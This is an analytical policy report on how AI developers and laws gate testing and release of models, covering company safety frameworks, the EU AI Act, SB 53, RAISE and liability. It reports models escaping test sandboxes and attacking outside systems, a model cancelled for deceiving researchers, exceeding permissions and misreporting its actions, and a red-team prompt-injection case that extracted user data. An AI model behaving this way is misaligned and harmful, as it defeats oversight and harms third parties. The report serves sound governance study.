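OpenAI said the new measures weren't simply a reaction to the incident, because it was raising its standards as its models improved. It added in its technical report that many of the methods for making models behave better had been in development well before July. This is to its credit, but it also means that OpenAI ran the tests without waiting for some protections it was already developing.

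Gioino reports that in late September, OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training again. A company that watches its tests more closely will discover more escapes, so this one doesn't necessarily mean the new rules had failed.

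## Company rules that tie release to safety checks

OpenAI's hacking test continued after the alert of 27 June 2026 because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. A company can make part of such a decision in advance, when nobody is in a hurry, by setting a release gate. A release gate is a rule that a product may not enter its next phase until it passes a specified check.

### The parts of a gate

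Suppose a software firm is building a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their accounts. Before anyone outside the firm uses it, testers must make 300 attempts to extract another customer's records. If any attempt succeeds, the firm can't release the chatbot. The head of security decides whether it has passed. Only the chief executive can overrule that decision, and must do so in writing.

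A company rule that ties release to a safety check specifies the check, the threshold for passing, who decides, who can overrule that decision, and which phase triggers the check. A problem with any of these can make the rule fail.

This threshold is less strict than it sounds. If one attempt in a hundred would normally succeed, all 300 would still fail about 5 per cent of the time. A pass therefore makes a success rate above 1 per cent unlikely, but a rate of 0.1 per cent would usually go undetected. That may be good enough for a pilot with 50 known customers. After a general release, strangers might make 10,000 attempts a month, and a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean ten leaks.

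The event that triggers the check matters even more. If the firm ran the same check only before general availability, it could truthfully say that every finished product had passed, but pilot customers could use the chatbot for months before anyone deliberately attacked it. If its trials took a year, as Google's alpha and beta tests together typically do, outside users would go without the check's protection for that year, and employees for longer.

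A firm can set several checkpoints, with stricter requirements as more people are exposed to the product. It might require a login before anyone loads real records, the 300 attacks before the first pilot, and full red teaming before general availability. Running every check at the start would be wasteful because many products never get past the trial stage.

Anthropic adopted a graded rule of this kind in October 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The stricter safeguards required intensive red teaming for systems open to general users. For internal use, safety testing and use by trusted customers, they required access controls and monitoring instead. Anthropic's hacking evaluations in 2026 lacked live monitoring, but the company had aimed the 2024 standard mainly at people who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

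Someone also has to enforce the gate. Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

### Which phases the safety frameworks cover

The best-known release checks at large AI developers are in their frontier safety frameworks, company policies on catastrophic risks such as AI helping people make biological weapons. Twelve companies had published one by late 2025. Most harms in ordinary product trials, such as a leaked customer database or a chatbot that flatters its users, would normally fall under other rules.

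The current version of Anthropic's rules took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering every publicly deployed model. The report must also cover a model used only inside the company if Anthropic determines that the model's potential to sabotage the company's work or automate AI research poses significantly greater risks than those already reported. Any internal model that does large-scale research without human involvement must be included automatically.

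Anthropic's rule is partly a duty to report rather than a condition of release. Between Risk Reports, the company must publish an analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish, starting only when it determines that the risks are greater. Staff can therefore use the model for weeks before the analysis appears.

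Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approves relevant decisions about development and deployment. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

The policy doesn't define "publicly deployed" or "internally deployed". A release open to everyone is public on any ordinary reading, even if it's labelled experimental. A preview for invited customers is harder to classify, because it is neither open to the public nor confined to the company.

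OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, set a more conventional condition for launches. A model that reached a "High" level of dangerous ability needed adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development. The framework applied to every frontier model OpenAI planned to deploy externally, which would normally include previews. It also applied to important agents used only inside the company if they were a large advance on earlier systems. But OpenAI could test a model at the High level in-house before its deployment safeguards were in force. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised to introduce safeguards earlier in development.

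Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework required a review before an external launch once a model had reached one of the company's critical capability levels. The framework also required a review for large-scale internal use, but only if the model had reached a level related to speeding up AI research. A model with dangerous hacking abilities could therefore be widely used inside the company without a required review.

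Another weakness of gates based on ability is that a company has to test the model to know whether the gate applies. Under Google's method for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an experimental release could reach the public before anyone knew whether it needed a review.

### What happens when rivals are less careful

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a safety commitment that did not depend on anyone else. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless the company had put in place measures to keep the risks acceptable. Because it covered training as well as deployment, the commitment applied before a model existed.

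On 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It now describes the industry-wide measures as recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which was too little to prove that they were dangerous and too much to call them safe. More powerful models were available by the time longer studies finished.
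- Governments had acted slowly and were giving more attention to competitiveness than to safety.
- Some of the strongest protections might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic still makes some promises to delay, but they depend on its competitors and apply only to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

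| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of every competitor | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| One competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

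The table does not cover a close race against a careless competitor, when commercial pressure would be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but the company would decide that at the time.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. This is a reasonable worry about catastrophes that any company's model could cause, but a much weaker reason to relax protections against harms a company causes its own users, since a rival's carelessness does not make those users any safer. Under this argument, each company must also judge how careless its rivals are, and it has an obvious interest in finding them careless.

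Other developers have similar clauses. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and determine that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also had to stay more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

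The old promise worked while it was practical to keep. Anthropic credits it with better filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests, and says it put the stricter safeguards into force in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. But in the same month it narrowed the matching security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that criminals were more likely to get round the filters on a public one. That may well be true, but the change also made the release requirement easier to meet just as it came into use.

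### How the written promises score

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored all twelve policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 judgements.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

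| Area | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which includes who decides, who checks the decision and who can object. Companies can borrow many governance practices from older industries without waiting for research, so technical difficulty is a poor excuse for lacking them. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on that criterion, and only three other companies scored above zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

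Many policies also use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Neither outsiders nor employees who want to object to a launch can tell whether a company has broken such a rule.

A low score doesn't prove that a company is careless. The scores measure what companies have written down rather than what they do, and a company could do excellent testing without promising to, or ignore its promises. The policies are also new, while the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. Anthropic's 34 per cent applies to a policy that it replaced two months later. The new version added regular risk reports but dropped the unconditional promise, so the score is a poor guide to it.

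### Routine testing before a launch

Most product checks are more ordinary than these policies. Developers told GAO, the US audit office, about reviews that can delay a launch, but GAO's description does not make clear whether the reviews took place before a preview or only before the finished product was released.

Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 generative AI products by October 2024, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). When Microsoft set up the team in 2018, the team mainly looked for conventional security weaknesses. It later spent more of its time on harmful content. It also wrote software to automate some of its attacks, because there were too many products to test entirely by hand.

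Simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones. One model that could read images usually refused a typed request for help with illegal activity but often complied when testers wrote the instructions on top of a picture. In another operation, testers used requests in less common languages to learn which internal functions a system had. They then hid instructions in material the system would read, got it to write a program that ran those functions, and extracted private user data.

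An attack like that depends on the finished product as much as on the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model is much riskier when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with creative writing, and that tests of a model alone can miss weaknesses in the databases and filters around it. A laboratory's safety checks before releasing a model therefore can't replace checks by the company that releases a product built on it.

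Microsoft's published totals are good evidence that it tests many products, but they don't establish that it tested them before their previews. The totals sort the testing operations by year and by type of problem (safety or security), not by trial phase.

The red team finds problems but leaves the fixes to product teams, which usually have a launch date to meet. If nobody has set a safety threshold for release, a product can complete red teaming with serious weaknesses and still launch on time.

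### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it in late September because of internal test results. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected the new model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

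OpenAI reportedly cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet safety standards. Moon (2026) cites The New York Times for this explanation in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its permissions and whether it reported its own actions properly (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

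This is the clearest recent case of test results stopping a commercial release. OpenAI had a commercial motive as well as a safety motive to hold the model back, because the faults affected its main selling point. Customers who leave an agent to work alone have to trust it to stay within its limits and report honestly on what it did.

The decision probably hurt OpenAI less than cancelling a flagship product normally would. OpenAI had other new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other GPT-6 models the week before. It was also under close scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident. The case shows that OpenAI could stop a launch in those conditions, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if it had nothing else to sell and a rival had just overtaken it.

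Requiring a new model to do at least as well as its predecessor is a useful threshold because it is hard to dispute, but the standard is only as high as the predecessor's performance. If the older model deceived people in 5 per cent of difficult tasks, a new one that did so equally often would pass. The published accounts also do not make clear whether a fixed rule required the cancellation or OpenAI's leaders chose it after seeing the results.

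### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay came at a much earlier phase, pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment.

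Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait delays one internal use of the model, and company policies tend to cover internal use less than other phases.

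The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects these steps to have a small effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the group estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it suspects this is slightly too low. The forecast effect is shorter than the delay because the company's other research continues.

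The forecasters expect more from the waiting period if Anthropic keeps it throughout the years when AI takes over AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026) made separate calculations in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, but they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are not independent of the forecasters' results.

| Waiting period | Until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Until AI can do nearly all office work (Lifland) | Until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
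|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The total delay can exceed a single waiting period because the company waits again after each new model. The delay is still modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which Gould and Bostock describe as only slightly behind the new one.

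Critics thought these steps were far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of a canyon. He likens Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver ought to stop. Lifland considers the steps useful but wants a pause in AI research and an international agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

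That dispute is about how much time humanity gains before AI becomes dangerous, so the estimate of two to three days is the wrong measure of whether a company puts off security work. Protection for a model's weights must be in place by the time training begins, and Anthropic gave itself six extra weeks to improve it. Whether it used those weeks well will depend on how good its security is when training begins in January.

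The delay also went further than Anthropic's written policy clearly required. Amodei wrote that the company had "recently decided" to require a higher standard for the next generation of models. The company could decide to lower that standard a few months later.

### Which rules can survive commercial pressure

Both stops in 2026 depended heavily on the judgement of company leaders. Rules are most useful when those leaders would rather ignore them, and four kinds of rule might still work in that situation.

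**Independent sign-off** means that someone who doesn't gain from the launch must agree to it. Stelling and colleagues note that independent oversight helps other high-risk industries keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. AI companies have given outsiders access more often than authority. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), and Amodei says that they have begun work. These evaluators can find problems that managers would have missed or played down.

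Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers of a Risk Report may criticise it publicly but have no veto. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve a report when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose. This is a real check on one of the arguments most likely to tempt a company under pressure. Ordinarily, the chief executive makes the final decision with an employee.

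**Protected budgets** set aside money, staff or computing power that managers can't take for a launch. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received close to that amount. This suggests that a public promise is weak protection unless the team can claim what it was promised. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for making sure safety work has sufficient resources, but the company sets no amount.

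Both companies moved many engineers to safety and security work in 2026, which shows that they can find the people. But these transfers are temporary, and the leaders who decide on them also set the launch dates and can reverse them. Public goals with dates may help a little. Anthropic aimed to develop, by January 2027, an internal method that could find ways around its weapons filters as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October 2026, almost three months early. However, the goal wasn't binding, and Anthropic judged the result itself.

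**Automatic expiry** would switch a trial off on a fixed date unless it had passed the next gate. The case for it is mainly theoretical so far. In the earlier cost example, a company whose product survived its trial could save money by continuing to wait rather than spending $1.5m on the missing safeguard. If the trial expired, the company would lose $0.2m in revenue every week, so adding the safeguard would pay for itself in about eight weeks.

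An expiry date would be most useful for pilots that never officially end, such as a claims assistant that an insurer built for its own staff. A product team could get around it by extending the date, so someone outside the team would have to approve extensions. A hospital that depended on a trial product could also suffer if the product stopped without warning. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for very serious alerts is similar, because under both rules the work stops if nobody acts.

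**Safeguards on by default** have more experimental support, though it comes from ordinary programming. In the password experiments, a student who couldn't explain hashing still stored passwords well by using code built into the Spring framework. But students had to switch that code on, and none did unless they were asked for security. The same distinction applies between a filter that a cloud company offers as an option and one that runs on every new project.

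A default also has to cover tests of unfinished products. OpenAI's reasoning monitors didn't cover its hacking evaluations until after the Hugging Face incident. If engineers need to turn off a filter to measure a model's abilities, they can ask for an exception that names the filter, the test and the date the filter will be turned back on. All other safeguards, including the monitoring, stay on.

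## Law, liability and outside scrutiny before release

Anthropic was able to drop its unconditional safety promise in February 2026 because it had written the promise itself. A company can't rewrite a law, and breaking one can lead to a fine or a lawsuit. But many AI laws follow the pattern of product regulation, in which most duties begin when a product reaches the market. A company may therefore run much of a long trial before those duties apply.

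The table shows when each instrument starts to apply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are laws on the most powerful AI models.

| Instrument | When it begins to apply | What it requires then |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most powerful models | Start of training (European Commission) or market release (some lawyers) | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents |
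| EU AI Act, real-world tests of high-risk systems | Before the test | An approved plan and, usually, participants' consent |
| SB 53 and RAISE, public report | When a third party gets the model | Publish a safety document |
| SB 53 and RAISE, internal use | When the company uses the model "extensively" in-house | Review the risk assessments |
| RAISE, registration | Before developing or running a model in New York | File a statement with the state |
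| Liability | When somebody suffers harm, in any phase | Pay compensation if the victim wins |
| Compulsory insurance (a proposal) | Whenever lawmakers choose | Buy cover for catastrophic harm |

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols in place before they began training a model, according to a State Assembly analysis. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

### The EU's exemption for research and testing

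The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(8), in the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, adds that "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." The exemption also covers companies developing something to sell, because a passage in the Act's preamble, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, extends it to "product-oriented research".

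How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as reaching the market. According to *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, a guide by the law firm Weil, a company places a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on the market when it first supplies the model for use or distribution in the EU as part of its business, even for free. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) lists routes including a programming interface, a download, a cloud service and the company's own chatbot. This definition doesn't depend on whether the company considers the model finished, so calling a public release "experimental" makes no difference.

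A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, either to a customer or for its own use in the EU. The exemption may therefore stop applying before anyone outside the company has used the system.

The Act's rules for testing high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, on real people are closer to those for a medical trial than to those for an ordinary software beta. Under Article 60 as adopted in 2024, the company must submit a plan to a national authority for approval, usually get the participants' informed consent, and be able to reverse or ignore the system's decisions. The test can last up to six months and may be extended by six more.

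A company can also apply to join a regulatory sandbox, a trial that an authority supervises under an agreed plan. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority can't fine it for breaking the Act, but the company must still pay for harm to other people. A sandbox is most useful to a careful firm that is unsure what the rules require, and a company that wants to put off safety work has little reason to apply for supervision.

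Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have heavier duties. They must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", a phrase quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. Another law firm, Quinn Emanuel, explains that these duties begin as soon as a model meets the Act's criteria, but also that a "provider" is a company that places a model on the market, so it is unclear what duties a company has before it has released anything.

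OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a code of practice that supplements the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to continue developing a model only if they find its large-scale risks acceptable, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. In principle, this check applies during development, before a model is released. But Kwon and Casper point out that a company must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. If the model stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's procedures.

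### Does the exemption cover the 2026 incidents?

In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems. Read literally, the EU AI Act exempts testing before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Act is "product legislation" built around market release. He thinks experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype behind most of the activity, so on a narrow reading the Act might never have applied to that model.

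The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties apply to an advanced model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This makes sense for a model that a company later sells, because some of the dangers begin during training. It is harder to justify for a model that never reaches the market, because the Act's scope provision mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market.

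Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, suggests a way around this problem by reading the exemption for testing as ending with any deployment, including to a company's own staff. A separate exemption covers systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to speed up commercial model development wouldn't qualify. The Act's preamble also treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act's scope.

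These arguments work best for models that employees use every day, and less well for a hacking evaluation, which is much more clearly a test. If OpenAI's prototype ran only in tests, it could still be exempt, but if researchers also relied on it for their work, OpenAI had arguably put it into service. The exemption covers only work done before release, so it is also a poor fit for any model that a company was already selling at the time of the test.

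The rule on real-world conditions is of limited help to the Commission, because the Act defines real-world testing as trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The models did attack real systems, but OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep the attacks inside a simulation, so an accidental escape fits the definition poorly.

Which incidents companies must report is also disputed. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an earlier escape, in May. The Commission evidently thinks at least some accidents during testing fall under the Act.

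### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, restrict or recall them, and seek fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. A regulation in force since 10 August sets out how companies must give access to their models and how the Commission runs cases that could end in a fine. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the regulation.

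By mid-October the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office considered these documents insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. On 9 October the European Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

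Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. But a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December 2026, therefore, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or found that either company broke the law.

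A fine could be large enough to change a company's decisions. For a company with yearly sales of €50bn (an invented figure), the maximum would be €1.5bn. Even a 1 per cent chance of that fine has an expected cost of €15m, enough to pay for a lot of monitoring. But a company that believes the exemption covers its tests will not expect a fine.

The AI Office also needs people who can tell whether a test was safe. Before it gained its new powers, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the EU aimed to increase its capacity to evaluate models by 2027.

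Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that restricting a model is a limited remedy because the company can say it has shut that model down and now uses another. He suggested that regulators spell out in advance what they could require, such as limits on internet access until a company fixes its safety problems.

### California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both count a model as deployed when its developer makes it available to a third party, so previews can count as well as full launches. British lawmakers proposed a narrower definition to Google, under which a model is deployed only when anyone on the internet can use it.

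Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it gives a third party a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and any involvement of outsiders. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the report can be part of a system card or model card. If this rule had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, Google could not lawfully have waited 22 days to publish a card, but it could have published a short one on the first day.

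The two laws also cover some work before release. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state a confidential quarterly summary of their internal-use risk assessments. In California, the framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft.

Developers must review their assessments when deciding to deploy a model or to use it "extensively" internally, but neither law defines "extensively". A model might start with five researchers, spread to 50 engineers, and end up writing much of the company's code. The company never has to announce a launch along the way, so it can decide for itself when the use became extensive.

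State officials also can do little to check what companies tell them, because the laws require summaries rather than the underlying test results. Kwon and Casper contrast this with medicine, where American drug companies must give the regulator detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing. Drug regulators thus treat the trial itself as dangerous.

The rules on reporting accidents have a similar gap. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York allows 72 hours. Both states require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that neither law clearly required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to mass death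 or more than a billion dollars in damage.

The fourth kind of reportable incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and does so in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought OpenAI's incident might meet the first two conditions but doubted that it met the third. Reporting is meant to help governments find out what happened, but a developer may need to investigate for weeks before it knows whether all three conditions apply.

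Kwon and Casper describe a federal bill, introduced in September 2025, that would have little force against a model that never leaves its developer. The Federal Trade Commission has broader powers, enforcing a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices whether or not a product is finished. Patel (2026) reported on 1 October, in *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*, that the agency had opened a probe into AI risks. A probe does not establish that any company broke the law, and the report is weak evidence of how the agency would treat trials.

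### Employees who speak up

Employees can see an unprotected internal test more easily than regulators can. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for raising concerns and to give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act.

California's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a safety team would normally qualify, but a product engineer who was the first to notice that nobody was monitoring a hacking test might not. Other employment laws may help the engineer, but employees are less likely to speak up if they have to ask a lawyer first.

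The EU's general whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. But if the Act's research exemption covers a test, a report about that test may not concern a breach. The directive can still protect someone who had reasonable grounds to believe that the report was true and covered by the directive, but the dispute over the exemption makes it harder to judge in advance whether that protection would apply.

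### One model under three laws

Suppose a developer with offices in San Francisco, New York and Paris trains a general-purpose model large enough for all three laws to apply. In January its staff start using the model to write code. In April it invites 20 companies, three of them European, to try the model for free. In June it opens the model to the public with the label "experimental".

| Phase | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
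|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tool | Arguably applies once the Paris staff use it for real work | Internal-use rules and quarterly summaries, but no public report | Much the same, plus registration beforehand |
| Invited preview | Probably applies, because free supply to EU customers counts | Public report due, unless the preview is mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Much the same |
| Public "experimental" release | Applies | Public report due by the first day | Much the same |

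The label makes no difference in June but could matter in April, because under SB 53, giving a third party access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. Microsoft's early-access terms already limit customers to internal evaluation. A developer with similar terms could argue that it owes no public report yet, even if its customers have loaded real records. A regulator could reply that the customers were evaluating the model for their own business rather than helping to develop it.

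Whether EU law applies during the internal phase depends heavily on where staff use the model. If only the San Francisco staff used it, the company would have a better argument that it had not put anything into service in the EU. People in Europe could still be at risk, since a model that escapes from a server in California can attack a company in Paris.

### Making companies pay for harm

A court can order a company to pay for harm even if the product was still being tested. In the earlier cost model, greater liability raises the share of the harm that the company pays for, which makes putting off safety and security work less attractive. But the victim has to discover what happened and prove who caused it. Preview contracts may also limit what invited customers can claim, though they can't bind people who never signed them.

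The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Gori pointed out to Soares that a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. If an AI agent escaped from a test, a court would have to decide whether that defence is enough or whether to examine what the company did to prevent the escape. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a business such as Hugging Face would have to rely on other law.

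Even strong liability has little effect on a company that can't afford to pay. A law could require such a company to carry insurance, so that victims receive compensation and the insurer has a reason to demand precautions. But insurance creates moral hazard: a company takes less care because somebody else will pay.

Suppose the company in the cost model has to insure against the full $50m of harm. If the insurer charges the expected loss, an unprotected trial costs $2.5m to insure and a protected one almost nothing. Deferring the safeguard then costs $2.95m and building it first costs $1.8m, so the company builds it first. If the insurer can't distinguish protected trials from unprotected ones and charges $1m for either, deferring costs $1.45m and building first costs $2.8m, so the company defers. It would have built the safeguard first if it had been uninsured and had to pay for all the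 harm itself.

Trout sets two conditions for insurance to make an industry safer overall. The first is that companies are already taking too little care, for example because they couldn't pay for a disaster, are racing for market share or are overconfident. The second is that the insurer does enough to outweigh the moral hazard. It might price each company's risk individually, inspect its practices, refuse cover until it improves, or pay for safety research.

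Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than customers, and proposes a narrow insurance requirement for a few major AI developers. Ideally, they would all buy cover from one specialised insurer that they owned together. That insurer wouldn't have to cut prices to compete, and each developer would have a reason to care about the others' accidents. The rule would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because they don't really transfer the risk.

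A broad insurance requirement with low limits would work much less well. Competing insurers might charge too little to win customers, and some insurers have encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information that could be used against them in court. Liability and the fear of losing business already give companies some reason to prevent small accidents that harm customers, so insurance would add less there. Trout's proposal would therefore do little about the leaks and false answers that make up most of the ordinary risk in a chatbot trial.

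### The case against early rules

One purpose of a trial is to find out which safeguards a product needs. If the law required every safeguard before anyone outside the company used the product, companies would spend money on protections that turned out to be useless and would discover some real faults later. The California State Assembly's analysis quotes a warning that early measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if AI improves suddenly.

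The argument is strongest for small trials with little at stake, where the cost model also favoured waiting. It is much weaker for a test of whether a model can hack, because the developer is looking for a dangerous ability and doesn't need to expose outsiders to find it.

Small firms also suffer most from costs that don't depend on size. A safety report that cost $200,000 to prepare would take a fifth of a start-up's $1m budget, but only 0.02 per cent of a larger company's $1bn budget. Quinn Emanuel writes that the AI Act is significantly raising some developers' compliance costs and making them less competitive, though as a law firm that advises on compliance, it may see the most expensive cases.

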